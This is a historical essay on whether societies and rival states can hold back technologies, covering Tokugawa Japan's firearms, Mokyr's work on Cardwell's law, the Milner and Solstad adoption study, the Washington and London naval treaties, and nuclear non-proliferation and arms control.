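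Whichever side of the dispute is right, the shogunate had a near-monopoly of force inside Japan, and no foreign power was pressing it from outside. A lord who secretly developed a better gun would have had to use it against a much stronger coalition while his family was held in Edo, and the shogunate had no rival to keep up with. The economic historian Joel Mokyr repeated the popular version in a footnote to *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), where he wrote that the shogunate eliminated the production and use of muskets to keep a monopoly on violence. The shogunate did not eliminate them, but the motive he gave is well supported.

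Both conditions ended in the mid-nineteenth century. From the 1840s, before any American warship appeared, villagers began to see guns as weapons again because they feared masterless samurai and vagrants. After 1853 the shogunate and the domains hurried to acquire modern arms. In 1868 an alliance led by Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains whose loyalty the Tokugawa had always doubted, overthrew the shogunate.

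The case therefore fits the instability argument, but it gives neither side strong support. Military technology barely changed for two centuries and began to advance again when competition returned. For most of that time, however, the shogunate had no rival, so the case does not show whether competitors can agree on restraint and keep to it.

### Vested interests at home, rivals abroad

The historian of technology Donald Cardwell described a more general version of the pattern in 1972, when he wrote that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period". He added that, so far, another nation had always taken over when the leader slowed down. The first observation has become known as Cardwell's law.

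Mokyr explains it by politics. Almost every new technique leaves somebody worse off, typically people whose skills or equipment lose their value, and they have good reason to stop it. In a market they can do little, because a customer can vote for a product by buying it but cannot vote against it by staying at home. So the losers try to move the decision somewhere else. Mokyr writes a society's rule for accepting or rejecting a technique as a mixture:

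G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

Here G_M is the market's decision, G_D is the decision of a smaller body (a parliament, a court, a panel of experts, even a mob), and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of cases that the market and the smaller body decide. Opponents of a technique gain by reducing α and then winning over whoever decides instead.

Opponents of a new technology sometimes hold it back for a very long time. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), Mokyr describes the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. England outlawed it in 1551, enforced the ban until late in the eighteenth century and repealed it only in 1809. The scribes' guilds failed to stop the printing press in the 1460s, but later printers' guilds froze its design for three centuries. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law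 to keep Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. French armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts, a method later known as the American System. Mokyr doesn't regard all such resistance as foolish, because most new ideas are duds, and asbestos and lead additives in petrol probably did more harm than good.

Competition between economies may explain why progress has not stopped everywhere. Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, simulates the struggle between innovators and their opponents as a random process in which institutions also change. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy eventually stagnates and cannot recover. When several economies compete, Cardwell's Law does not hold for the world as a whole, even if it holds for each economy separately.

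Having many economies would delay a worldwide freeze in technology but would not by itself prevent one. Suppose an economy has an even chance of freezing in any century and never recovers. The chance that ten independent economies have all frozen is only 26 per cent after three centuries, but 99 per cent after ten. Progress lasts only if the economies still advancing force the frozen ones open again, which military and commercial rivalry can do. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr cites the reforms of Peter the Great and the American panic over Sputnik in 1957. Rivalry also gave inventors and heretics somewhere to go when their own rulers clamped down on them. By the same reasoning, a government that ruled the whole world, or that could keep the world out as the shogunate did, would face no such pressure to change.

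Mokyr concedes that political fragmentation is not sufficient, and cites the Indian subcontinent as a counterexample. England's ban on the gig mill, a machine that finished cloth, is a smaller example. It lasted for centuries, even though England fought and traded against its neighbours throughout. Presumably the machine made too little difference to the country's security for anyone in government to take on the cloth workers. If so, the pressure to adopt a technology depends a good deal on what the technology is and on how threatened a government feels.

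### Twenty technologies over two centuries

The largest statistical test of that idea is in *Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*. They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They argue that governments stop protecting vested interests when the world becomes more competitive.

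They begin with a formal model. A government chooses how far to support a new technology, from s = 0 (block it) to s = 1. Firms that would lose by it reward the government for blocking it, and consumers reward it for letting the technology in. With probability p the country then falls into a dispute with another state, whose strength may lie anywhere between −γ and γ with equal likelihood. If the two sides differ in strength by more than an amount Δ, the weaker backs down. If they are closer than that, both escalate and either may win. The government ends up choosing s to maximise

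3V(s) + g_f(s) + g_c(s),

where V is the expected payoff from disputes, g_f the firms' payoff from the technology and g_c the consumers'. V counts three times because government, firms and consumers all suffer when the country loses.

Technology makes the country stronger, and extra strength is most useful against an adversary of roughly equal power. The chance that an adversary is close enough in power for both sides to escalate is Δ/γ. With Δ = 1, it is one in two if γ is 2 and one in four if γ is 4. When γ is large, most other states are so much stronger or weaker that a few more railways would make no difference, so the government loses nothing by pleasing the firms. Milner and Solstad show that a larger γ also means that fewer states hold more of the power, so the model predicts slower adoption when power is concentrated.

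The adoption data come from an existing dataset on twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, with about 16,000 observations added for the years since 1990. They cover nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The measure of adoption is the yearly change in the logarithm of units per head, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones. The data exclude a technology once its heaviest user begins to use less of it, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived does not appear technologically backward.

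Their measure of concentration starts from each state's average share, π, of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. With n states,

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

This measure is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent would score 0.6. The actual figure ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

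In the main estimate, a one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, raises the average adoption rate from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Use per head then doubles in a little over 12 years instead of a little over 16. The effect is larger than that of a change of the same size, in standard deviations, in a country's political regime or its involvement in civil or foreign war.

Concentration and adoption might move together for some other reason, or adoption might redistribute power. Milner and Solstad first apply a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past values allow. Past concentration helps to predict adoption at lags of one to four years, but past adoption does not help to predict concentration. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that this establishes an order in time, not a cause.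 Two further statistical methods, meant to account for feedback between the series and for trends that coincide by chance, mostly give the same answer.

The finding also holds under many changes to the sample and the measures. It holds for major and minor powers separately, inside and outside Europe, and for the twentieth century alone. It also holds after excluding a country's own resources from the concentration figure it faces, dropping steel and energy from the index, and controlling for the Cold War, the years just after the world wars or the pace of invention. Removing televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, strengthens the relationship by about 20 per cent, as the theory predicts.

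By 1853 the Swedish parliament had refused to pay for railways for more than 25 years. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon approved large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. The military value of railways was already well known, so a new discovery does not explain the change. In the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. The case is good evidence that a foreign threat can break a domestic deadlock, but weaker evidence about concentration, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845.

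The size of the effect calls for some caution. Every country faces essentially the same concentration figure in a given year, so the 82,567 observations behind the main estimate contain fewer than 200 independent values of concentration. The yearly averages are a fairer test, and the relationship is clear there too, but it shrinks by about a third when Milner and Solstad allow for the spread of democracy. The index of power also includes steel and energy, which depend on technology, though the check without them eases this concern.

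### From adoption to agreed restraint

The choice of technologies matters more for the instability argument than any of this. The twenty technologies are in the data because many countries came to use them widely, so one that states successfully held back could not appear. This is the reverse of the selection problem in lists of abandoned inventions. The study can therefore show that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technologies that spread anyway, but not how often rivalry fails to bring about adoption.

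Even for those twenty technologies, rivalry seems to affect the speed of adoption more than whether it happens. The same estimate implies that use still grew by about 2.9 per cent a year when power was one standard deviation more concentrated than average. The result also concerns copying, and Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these technologies. The evidence therefore supports the step in the argument where laggards follow a leader who already has the new technology. It has little bearing on whether anyone would break ranks to develop it first, and hence on slowdowns at the frontier.

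The data also do not distinguish rivals that have agreed to hold back, and can check on one another, from rivals that have not. Milner and Solstad suggest that a few dominant states can cooperate more easily than many equal ones to withhold technology from others, and they cite American and Soviet efforts to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

This evidence does suggest that domestic opposition alone is a weak basis for restraint in a country with something to fear from abroad. Swedish opponents kept public money out of railways for a generation, then lost the debate because of a war more than a thousand miles away in which Sweden was not fighting.

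## The battleship treaties of 1922 to 1936

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, then began building warships against one another. In 1922 they agreed to stop building capital ships, the most powerful kind. These were battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers, and most naval officers expected them to decide any war at sea. Apart from two British ships that the agreement allowed, none of the three countries began another capital ship until 1937. Unlike the Tokugawa shogunate, each of them had strong rivals abroad, so the case tests whether competitors can agree to hold back.

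### Three building programmes

In 1916 the US Congress authorised 156 warships, including 16 capital ships. President Woodrow Wilson wanted a navy as strong as any other, partly to gain leverage in negotiations with Britain. Japan had an "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

Britain first tried holding back alone. After the First World War it cancelled three battle cruisers and kept its naval budget down, hoping the Americans would do the same. Maurer's essay in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) describes how this failed. The American programme went on, and by the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to build again. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, said that entering a naval race with the United States might be a bigger decision than going to war in 1914.

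The race was expensive for all three countries. Naval construction was taking as much as a third of Japan's national budget, according to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985). A British admiral estimated that a Pacific fleet able to match Japan's would cost £14 million a year to run, not counting new ships. The race also would not have given any country much of a lead. Thomas Buckley, in the Goldstein and Maurer volume, cites an estimate that completing all three programmes would have left American, British and Japanese tonnage in 1928 in a ratio of 10 to 11 to 9.

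### What the powers gave up

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies stop building capital ships at once and scrap many that they had. Three months later they signed a treaty, together with France and Italy. These are the main terms for the three largest navies, from His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924):

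| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed capital ships to scrap at the start | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfinished or planned capital ships to give up | 13 | 4 | 14 |
| Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

The limits set a 5:5:3 ratio of capital ship tonnage among the three navies. France and Italy could each have up to 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of carriers.

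No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain's *Hood*, already in service, weighed 41,200 tons. For ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, no signatory could begin a new capital ship, except for the two British ones and a small allowance for France and Italy. After that, a navy could replace ships once they were 20 years old. The treaty named the ships to be scrapped and set out how to scrap them. Within six months their owners had to remove the guns, the ammunition and either the side armour or the engines, and within eighteen months they had to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets.

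States usually prefer to trade away old weapons and protect promising new ones. Maurer points out that these powers mostly did the opposite, keeping older battleships and abandoning the ones that would have used the lessons of the war. The treaty therefore slowed advances in battleship design as well as limiting the number of battleships.

The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines or Guam, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa (now Taiwan) or several other island groups. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

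### Why they signed

Hughes was offering to give up ships that the United States might never have paid for. Two leading senators had told the American delegation that Congress would not fund the navy's plans. President Warren Harding still told a journalist that if the other powers refused, "then the United States is going to go to it". The threat had some force, because a foreign refusal of such a generous-looking offer would have helped Harding get the money. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, a member of the delegation, privately expected Britain and Japan to refuse.

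Britain owed the United States a great deal of money and doubted that it could win a shipbuilding race against a richer country. The treaty gave it equality with the United States in capital ships without the expense of a race. In return, Britain accepted the end of its alliance with Japan, which the Americans saw as a threat to their interests in Asia.

Japan had the hardest choice. Its navy had long held that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength. In the same volume, Sadao Asada traces this figure to the belief that a fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. Japanese planners therefore expected to win at a ratio of 10 to 7, which would make the American fleet 43 per cent stronger than theirs, and to lose at 10 to 6, which would make it 67 per cent stronger.

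Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. In return for the lower ratio, Japan got the freeze on fortifications, which left the Americans without a strong base near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped. To balance it, the Americans finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

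The Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams throughout the talks because Herbert Yardley's small code-breaking bureau in New York had broken the Japanese codes. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told its delegates that they could accept 5:5:3 if pressed, and Yardley's staff had decoded the message by 2 December. Japan agreed about a week later. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Hughes had only to keep pressing, because he knew the Japanese would give way.

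Markle thinks the telegrams mattered less than that. By 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its message, Hughes had already decided to stand by the original ratio. The American ambassador in Tokyo had also reported that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement. The dates support Markle. The decoded telegram probably made it easier for Hughes to hold to a policy he had already chosen.

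### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty gave no power the right to inspect another's shipyards. Each power only had to tell the others when it began a replacement ship, how large the ship was and when it was finished. This was nearly enough for battleships, because they are huge, they look nothing like merchant ships, and the treaty's timetable allowed three years to build one. A rival could expect to notice a forbidden battleship in time to start building too, and such warning makes restraint possible when competitors can respond to each other.

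Smaller violations were much harder to see, because an observer on the quay could count a ship's guns but could not weigh the ship. Buckley writes that the lack of verification left room for violations large and small, and that most of the serious ones came in the 1930s. British officials complained that the Americans were improving their old battleships in ways the treaty forbade. Markle, citing a classified history by a naval officer, recounts that the Americans learned the true speed of a rebuilt Japanese battleship, the *Nagato*, only by breaking a naval code. They then made their own new battleships faster. Countries could hide improvements to individual ships, but they could not hide an extra battle fleet.

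### The rivalry moves to other ships

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have. Hughes had wanted the 5:5:3 ratio to cover these ships too, but France, unhappy with its small share of battleships, refused. The British wanted more cruisers and would probably have blocked the idea if the French had not.

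Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes. Japan and France used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the Americans tried to extend the ratio to cruisers. Britain said it needed 50 to 70 of them to protect its empire, and the talks failed. Two years later Congress authorised 15 more cruisers.

The treaty also helped aircraft carriers by letting each power convert two of its condemned capital ships into them. The Americans converted the unfinished battle cruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. American naval spending stayed at about $350 million a year through the 1920s, and the historian William Braisted suggested to Buckley that the money for battleships was largely moved to the two carriers and naval aviation rather than saved. If so, the halt in battleship building helped to develop the carriers and aircraft that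 would largely replace battleships.

The treaty still had an effect despite the cruiser race. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. The three navies had been planning capital ships several times the size of a treaty cruiser, including British designs of 48,000 tons.

In 1930 a second conference, in London, closed part of the gap. The first article of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the halt in new capital ships to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to scrap nine more capital ships between them and to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got a ratio above 60 per cent in these smaller ships. France and Italy refused to limit theirs, so the treaty allowed the other three to exceed their limits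 if French or Italian building threatened them.

### Japan leaves

Many Japanese naval officers hated the 1922 ratio from the start. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) follows their growing opposition through the 1920s to an open clash over the 1930 London treaty. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted that treaty over the naval staff's objections. The next year the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, and civilian control over the armed forces weakened. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) describes how the navy demanded drastic changes to the whole treaty system in 1934.

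The 1922 treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. By then Britain, France and the United States had signed a weaker agreement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (also reproduced by NavWeaps), which limited the size of ships and guns and required them to exchange information about their building, but dropped the ratios. Japan stayed out and went on to build the *Yamato* class, giant battleships that the treaties had ruled out.

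Japan therefore ended the restraint openly, with two years' warning. If the other powers responded slowly or fell behind, it was not because a secret advance left them too little time.

### Whether the treaties were worth having

Historians who defend the treaties point to the fifteen years in which nobody built the giant battleships planned in 1921. Maurer also credits the Washington conference with preventing a cold war between Britain and the United States. The financial saving is less certain, and Buckley notes that no historian has worked it out. The Americans did not have to finish, crew and repair the ships of the 1916 programme, but they had to build replacements in the late 1930s, after closing shipyards and losing skilled workers. The replacements cost slightly more but were better ships.

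The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz doubts that the treaty made much difference, arguing that governments short of money would have cut their programmes anyway. Congress was reluctant to pay, which gives his view some support. But Britain had already decided to build again, and its attempt to lead by example had failed. Most delegates also came to Washington expecting a deal that would let much of the building continue. The treaty probably prevented some battleships from being built, though fewer than its lists suggest.

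Others think the treaties did harm. The British historian Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history" and believed that Britain should have kept its Japanese alliance and built more ships. Goldstein and Maurer argue more mildly in their introduction that the treaties kept Britain and the United States from rearming fast enough in the 1930s. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had warned in 1921 that shipyards left idle for ten years would lose the ability to build large warships. A long halt can therefore make a country slower to respond when a rival starts building again.

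American weakness is harder to blame on the treaties, because three administrations built fewer ships than the treaties allowed. In 1930, reaching the permitted level would have cost more than a billion dollars. Since the United States would not pay for the ships it was allowed, it probably would not have built the ones it had given up. Maurer thinks the worst mistake came in the 1930s, when British and American leaders tried to preserve the limits instead of starting to build when Japan rejected them.

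Between 1922 and 1934, Japan's aims changed more than the facts about battleships did. The government that signed in 1922 wanted relief from the cost of the naval race and good relations with Britain and the United States. Its successors, after the Great Depression and the fighting in China, cared more about expansion in Asia. Buckley argues that Hughes understood that such aims mattered and tied the limits on ships to political agreements about the Pacific and China, while the conferences of 1927, 1930 and 1936 dealt only with ships. But more agreements of that kind probably would not have kept Japan in the naval treaties, because the treaty on China was the first of the Washington agreements to fail, several years before the limits on battleships.

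## Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy told reporters that month he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and gave this as his reason to keep negotiating a ban on nuclear tests (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were six in 1970, counting Israel. There are nine today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

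The nine arsenals differ enormously in size. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in their regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate the number of warheads at the start of 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement:

| Country | First nuclear explosion | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
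| France | 1960 | 370 |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |

Kennedy was describing a fear, so the gap between his 20 nuclear states and today's nine does not measure how well prevention worked. Counting the countries that took steps towards a bomb is more useful. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored the option, 17 started weapons programmes and ten got weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Maas's survey of restraint has a similar total. Most of the other 160 or so countries could not have built a bomb or had no use for one.

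### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

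In exchange, the five promise not to hand over weapons or help anyone else make them. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Article VI, they also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

For many non-nuclear countries, the most valuable part of the treaty is probably their neighbours' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. As in a stag hunt, a government may prefer a region without nuclear weapons but still want its own if it suspects that a rival is building them.

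Inspections give countries some assurance that their neighbours are complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-nuclear parties must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or as highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For material that could go almost directly into a weapon, it aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month, because a country might be able to make a bomb in that time.

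Inspection works only for material that the inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

Export controls are the next barrier. The treaty forbids the sale of nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless the material will be under inspection. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a common list of controlled goods and agreed to be especially cautious about exporting technology for enrichment, which concentrates the uranium-235 that bombs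 need, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

Finally, a country may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It can therefore build an enrichment plant lawfully, under inspection, and withdraw when it is already close to a bomb. The battleship treaty of 1922 required two years' notice.

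### Why most countries stopped or never started

Making a nuclear bomb is difficult, and later projects have succeeded less often and taken longer than earlier ones. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counts seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. By Bostrom's argument about neglected technologies, the later projects should have been easier, because the physics was better known and the equipment had improved.

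Hymans blames the slowdown mostly on rulers who interfered with their own scientists. Export controls and inspections also began around 1970 and could have caused it, and his figures cannot separate the two causes. Either way, a project that takes 17 years gives other countries a long time to respond. Technical difficulty does little to explain why some rich industrial countries don't have the bomb. Sweden had uranium, reactors and able engineers, and worked towards a bomb for about two decades before it gave up in the 1960s. The bomb would have taken money from the rest of the Swedish armed forces, many voters disliked it, and the government thought the United States would probably help in a war.

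South Korea offers clearer evidence about alliances. After the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee doubted the American guarantee, so he started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and in early 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase. Fear of losing what remained of the guarantee helped to stop the programme. An alliance thus reduces a country's wish for a bomb and gives its protector a means of pressure. It is not always enough, since Britain and France built their own weapons while allied with the United States.

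The Soviet Union also kept its Eastern European allies from building bombs, and it persuaded North Korea to join the NPT in 1985 by promising reactors. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and despite their rivalry, both governments pressed South Africa not to test.

Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions works mainly by deterring governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Looking only at countries that were sanctioned, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which went on building weapons anyway, is therefore misleading. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, and the prospect of losing these deters them. The other two are isolated and go ahead despite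 the sanctions. A count of the sanctions the United States actually imposed would show two failures in two attempts, even though the threat stopped eight of the ten countries.

Miller dates the credible threat to American laws of 1976 and 1977, which required the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting inspections. In data on the world's countries from 1950 to 2000, he finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start programmes after that, while isolated states did not. This difference is better evidence of the threat's effect than a fall in the total number of programmes, which the NPT or the easing of old rivalries might also explain. But programmes that a threat prevented leave no records, so the files on South Korea and Taiwan, which Miller also studied, are more direct evidence that American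 threats changed a government's mind.

The role of norms is harder to establish. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) finds that countries that ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that countries with no interest in the bomb join more readily. But the treaty brings inspectors as well as a sense of obligation, and the finding does not show which of them matters. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined and then worked on weapons in secret. Their secrecy suggests that they expected consequences if caught, but it is not evidence that they thought the rule was right.

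No single explanation covers all the cases. The evidence is strongest for American guarantees and threats, but mainly among American allies. For most countries, the lack of any strong wish for a bomb is probably enough to explain why they didn't build one. Governments that badly wanted a bomb and had little to lose by angering the United States tested whether the treaty could restrain them.

### South Africa and North Korea

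South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled soon after taking office. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, after which inspectors confirmed that the bombs were gone. The danger that had justified the bombs was fading, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and many observers suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

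South Africa's case shows that a country can give up nuclear weapons after building them. But it did so when it needed them least and had much to gain from disarming, so the case is weak evidence about countries that still feel threatened. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s, though Moscow had controlled the launch codes.

North Korea is the clearest defection. In 1992, soon after inspections began, the IAEA found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. The deal broke down in 2002 amid American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. It has now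 carried out six tests, one with a yield of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The false declaration was discovered 14 years before the first test, so detection was not the main problem. Nobody had a response that was both effective and tolerable. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul if the United States attacked, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Early detection therefore failed to deter North Korea, although it deters defectors in the repeated game. South Korea and Japan have so far not built their own bombs in reply, so North Korea's defection has not set off the chain that Kennedy feared.

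### The arsenals that kept growing

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did almost nothing to restrain the states that already had them. The world had roughly 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the number peaked at about 70,300 in 1986.

The weapons also became far more powerful. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. In 1954 the United States tested a device a thousand times as powerful, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one more than three thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After that, designers worked mostly on accuracy and on warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

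Attempts to restrain nuclear weapons began with limits on testing. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated, though no binding agreement required it. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a long series of explosions that it had obviously prepared in advance. The United States resumed within about two weeks, though its first tests were modest.

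The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to check them. Kennedy had told reporters in March that both sides accepted inspection in principle and were arguing about whether to have seven visits a year or three. Explosions above ground were easier to detect from outside the country, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of the superpowers' agreements.

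Kennedy cared about the spread of nuclear weapons as much as about the superpowers' own arsenals, since he thought a new nuclear country might need only 10 or 15 tests to improve on the Hiroshima bomb. He reassured the generals that the 1963 treaty would not slow American weapons work. He said the United States had carried out 97 underground tests in two years and would continue with "a vigorous series". A further treaty, in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles, recounts that this treaty then remained before the US Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

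The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 countries have signed it, but it is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States. Even so, testing fell sharply. Countries conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty, over half of them American. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested.

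The test bans probably slowed the development of new warheads, because few generals would rely on a design that nobody had tested in a nuclear explosion. They had little effect on missiles, submarines and guidance systems, which engineers can test without one. A halt to testing also favors the countries that have already learned the most from it.

Limits on the weapons themselves came in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The agreement did not count warheads. Both sides fitted several to each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the rivalry moved to whatever the agreement had left out. (Strategic weapons are those with the range to strike the other superpower's homeland.)

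A second agreement that year, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, did restrain frontier technology. It confined each country to two small missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. The reasoning was that a country with a good shield might think it could strike first and survive the reply, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew in order to build defences against states such as North Korea. Both sides had doubted that the defences of the 1970s would work, which made them easy to give up.

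The United States also dropped some weapons on its own. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists cruise missiles with nuclear-powered engines among the projects the country abandoned because of risk or treaty commitments. Other countries may still take up an abandoned idea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile in October 2025 over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. The missile had failed catastrophically several times before and is probably years from service, so it is not clear that the United States lost anything by leaving the idea alone for six decades.

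The number of warheads in the world has fallen by 83 per cent since 1986. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. Kristensen and colleagues caution that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, and that officials often credit more recent agreements. The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War was the main cause. Once the two governments no longer expected to fight each other, they wanted fewer weapons, and the treaties let each side check that the other was cutting its arsenal. The treaties did not produce the cuts while the rivalry was at its height.

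### The position in late 2026

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the American and Russian strategic arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification.

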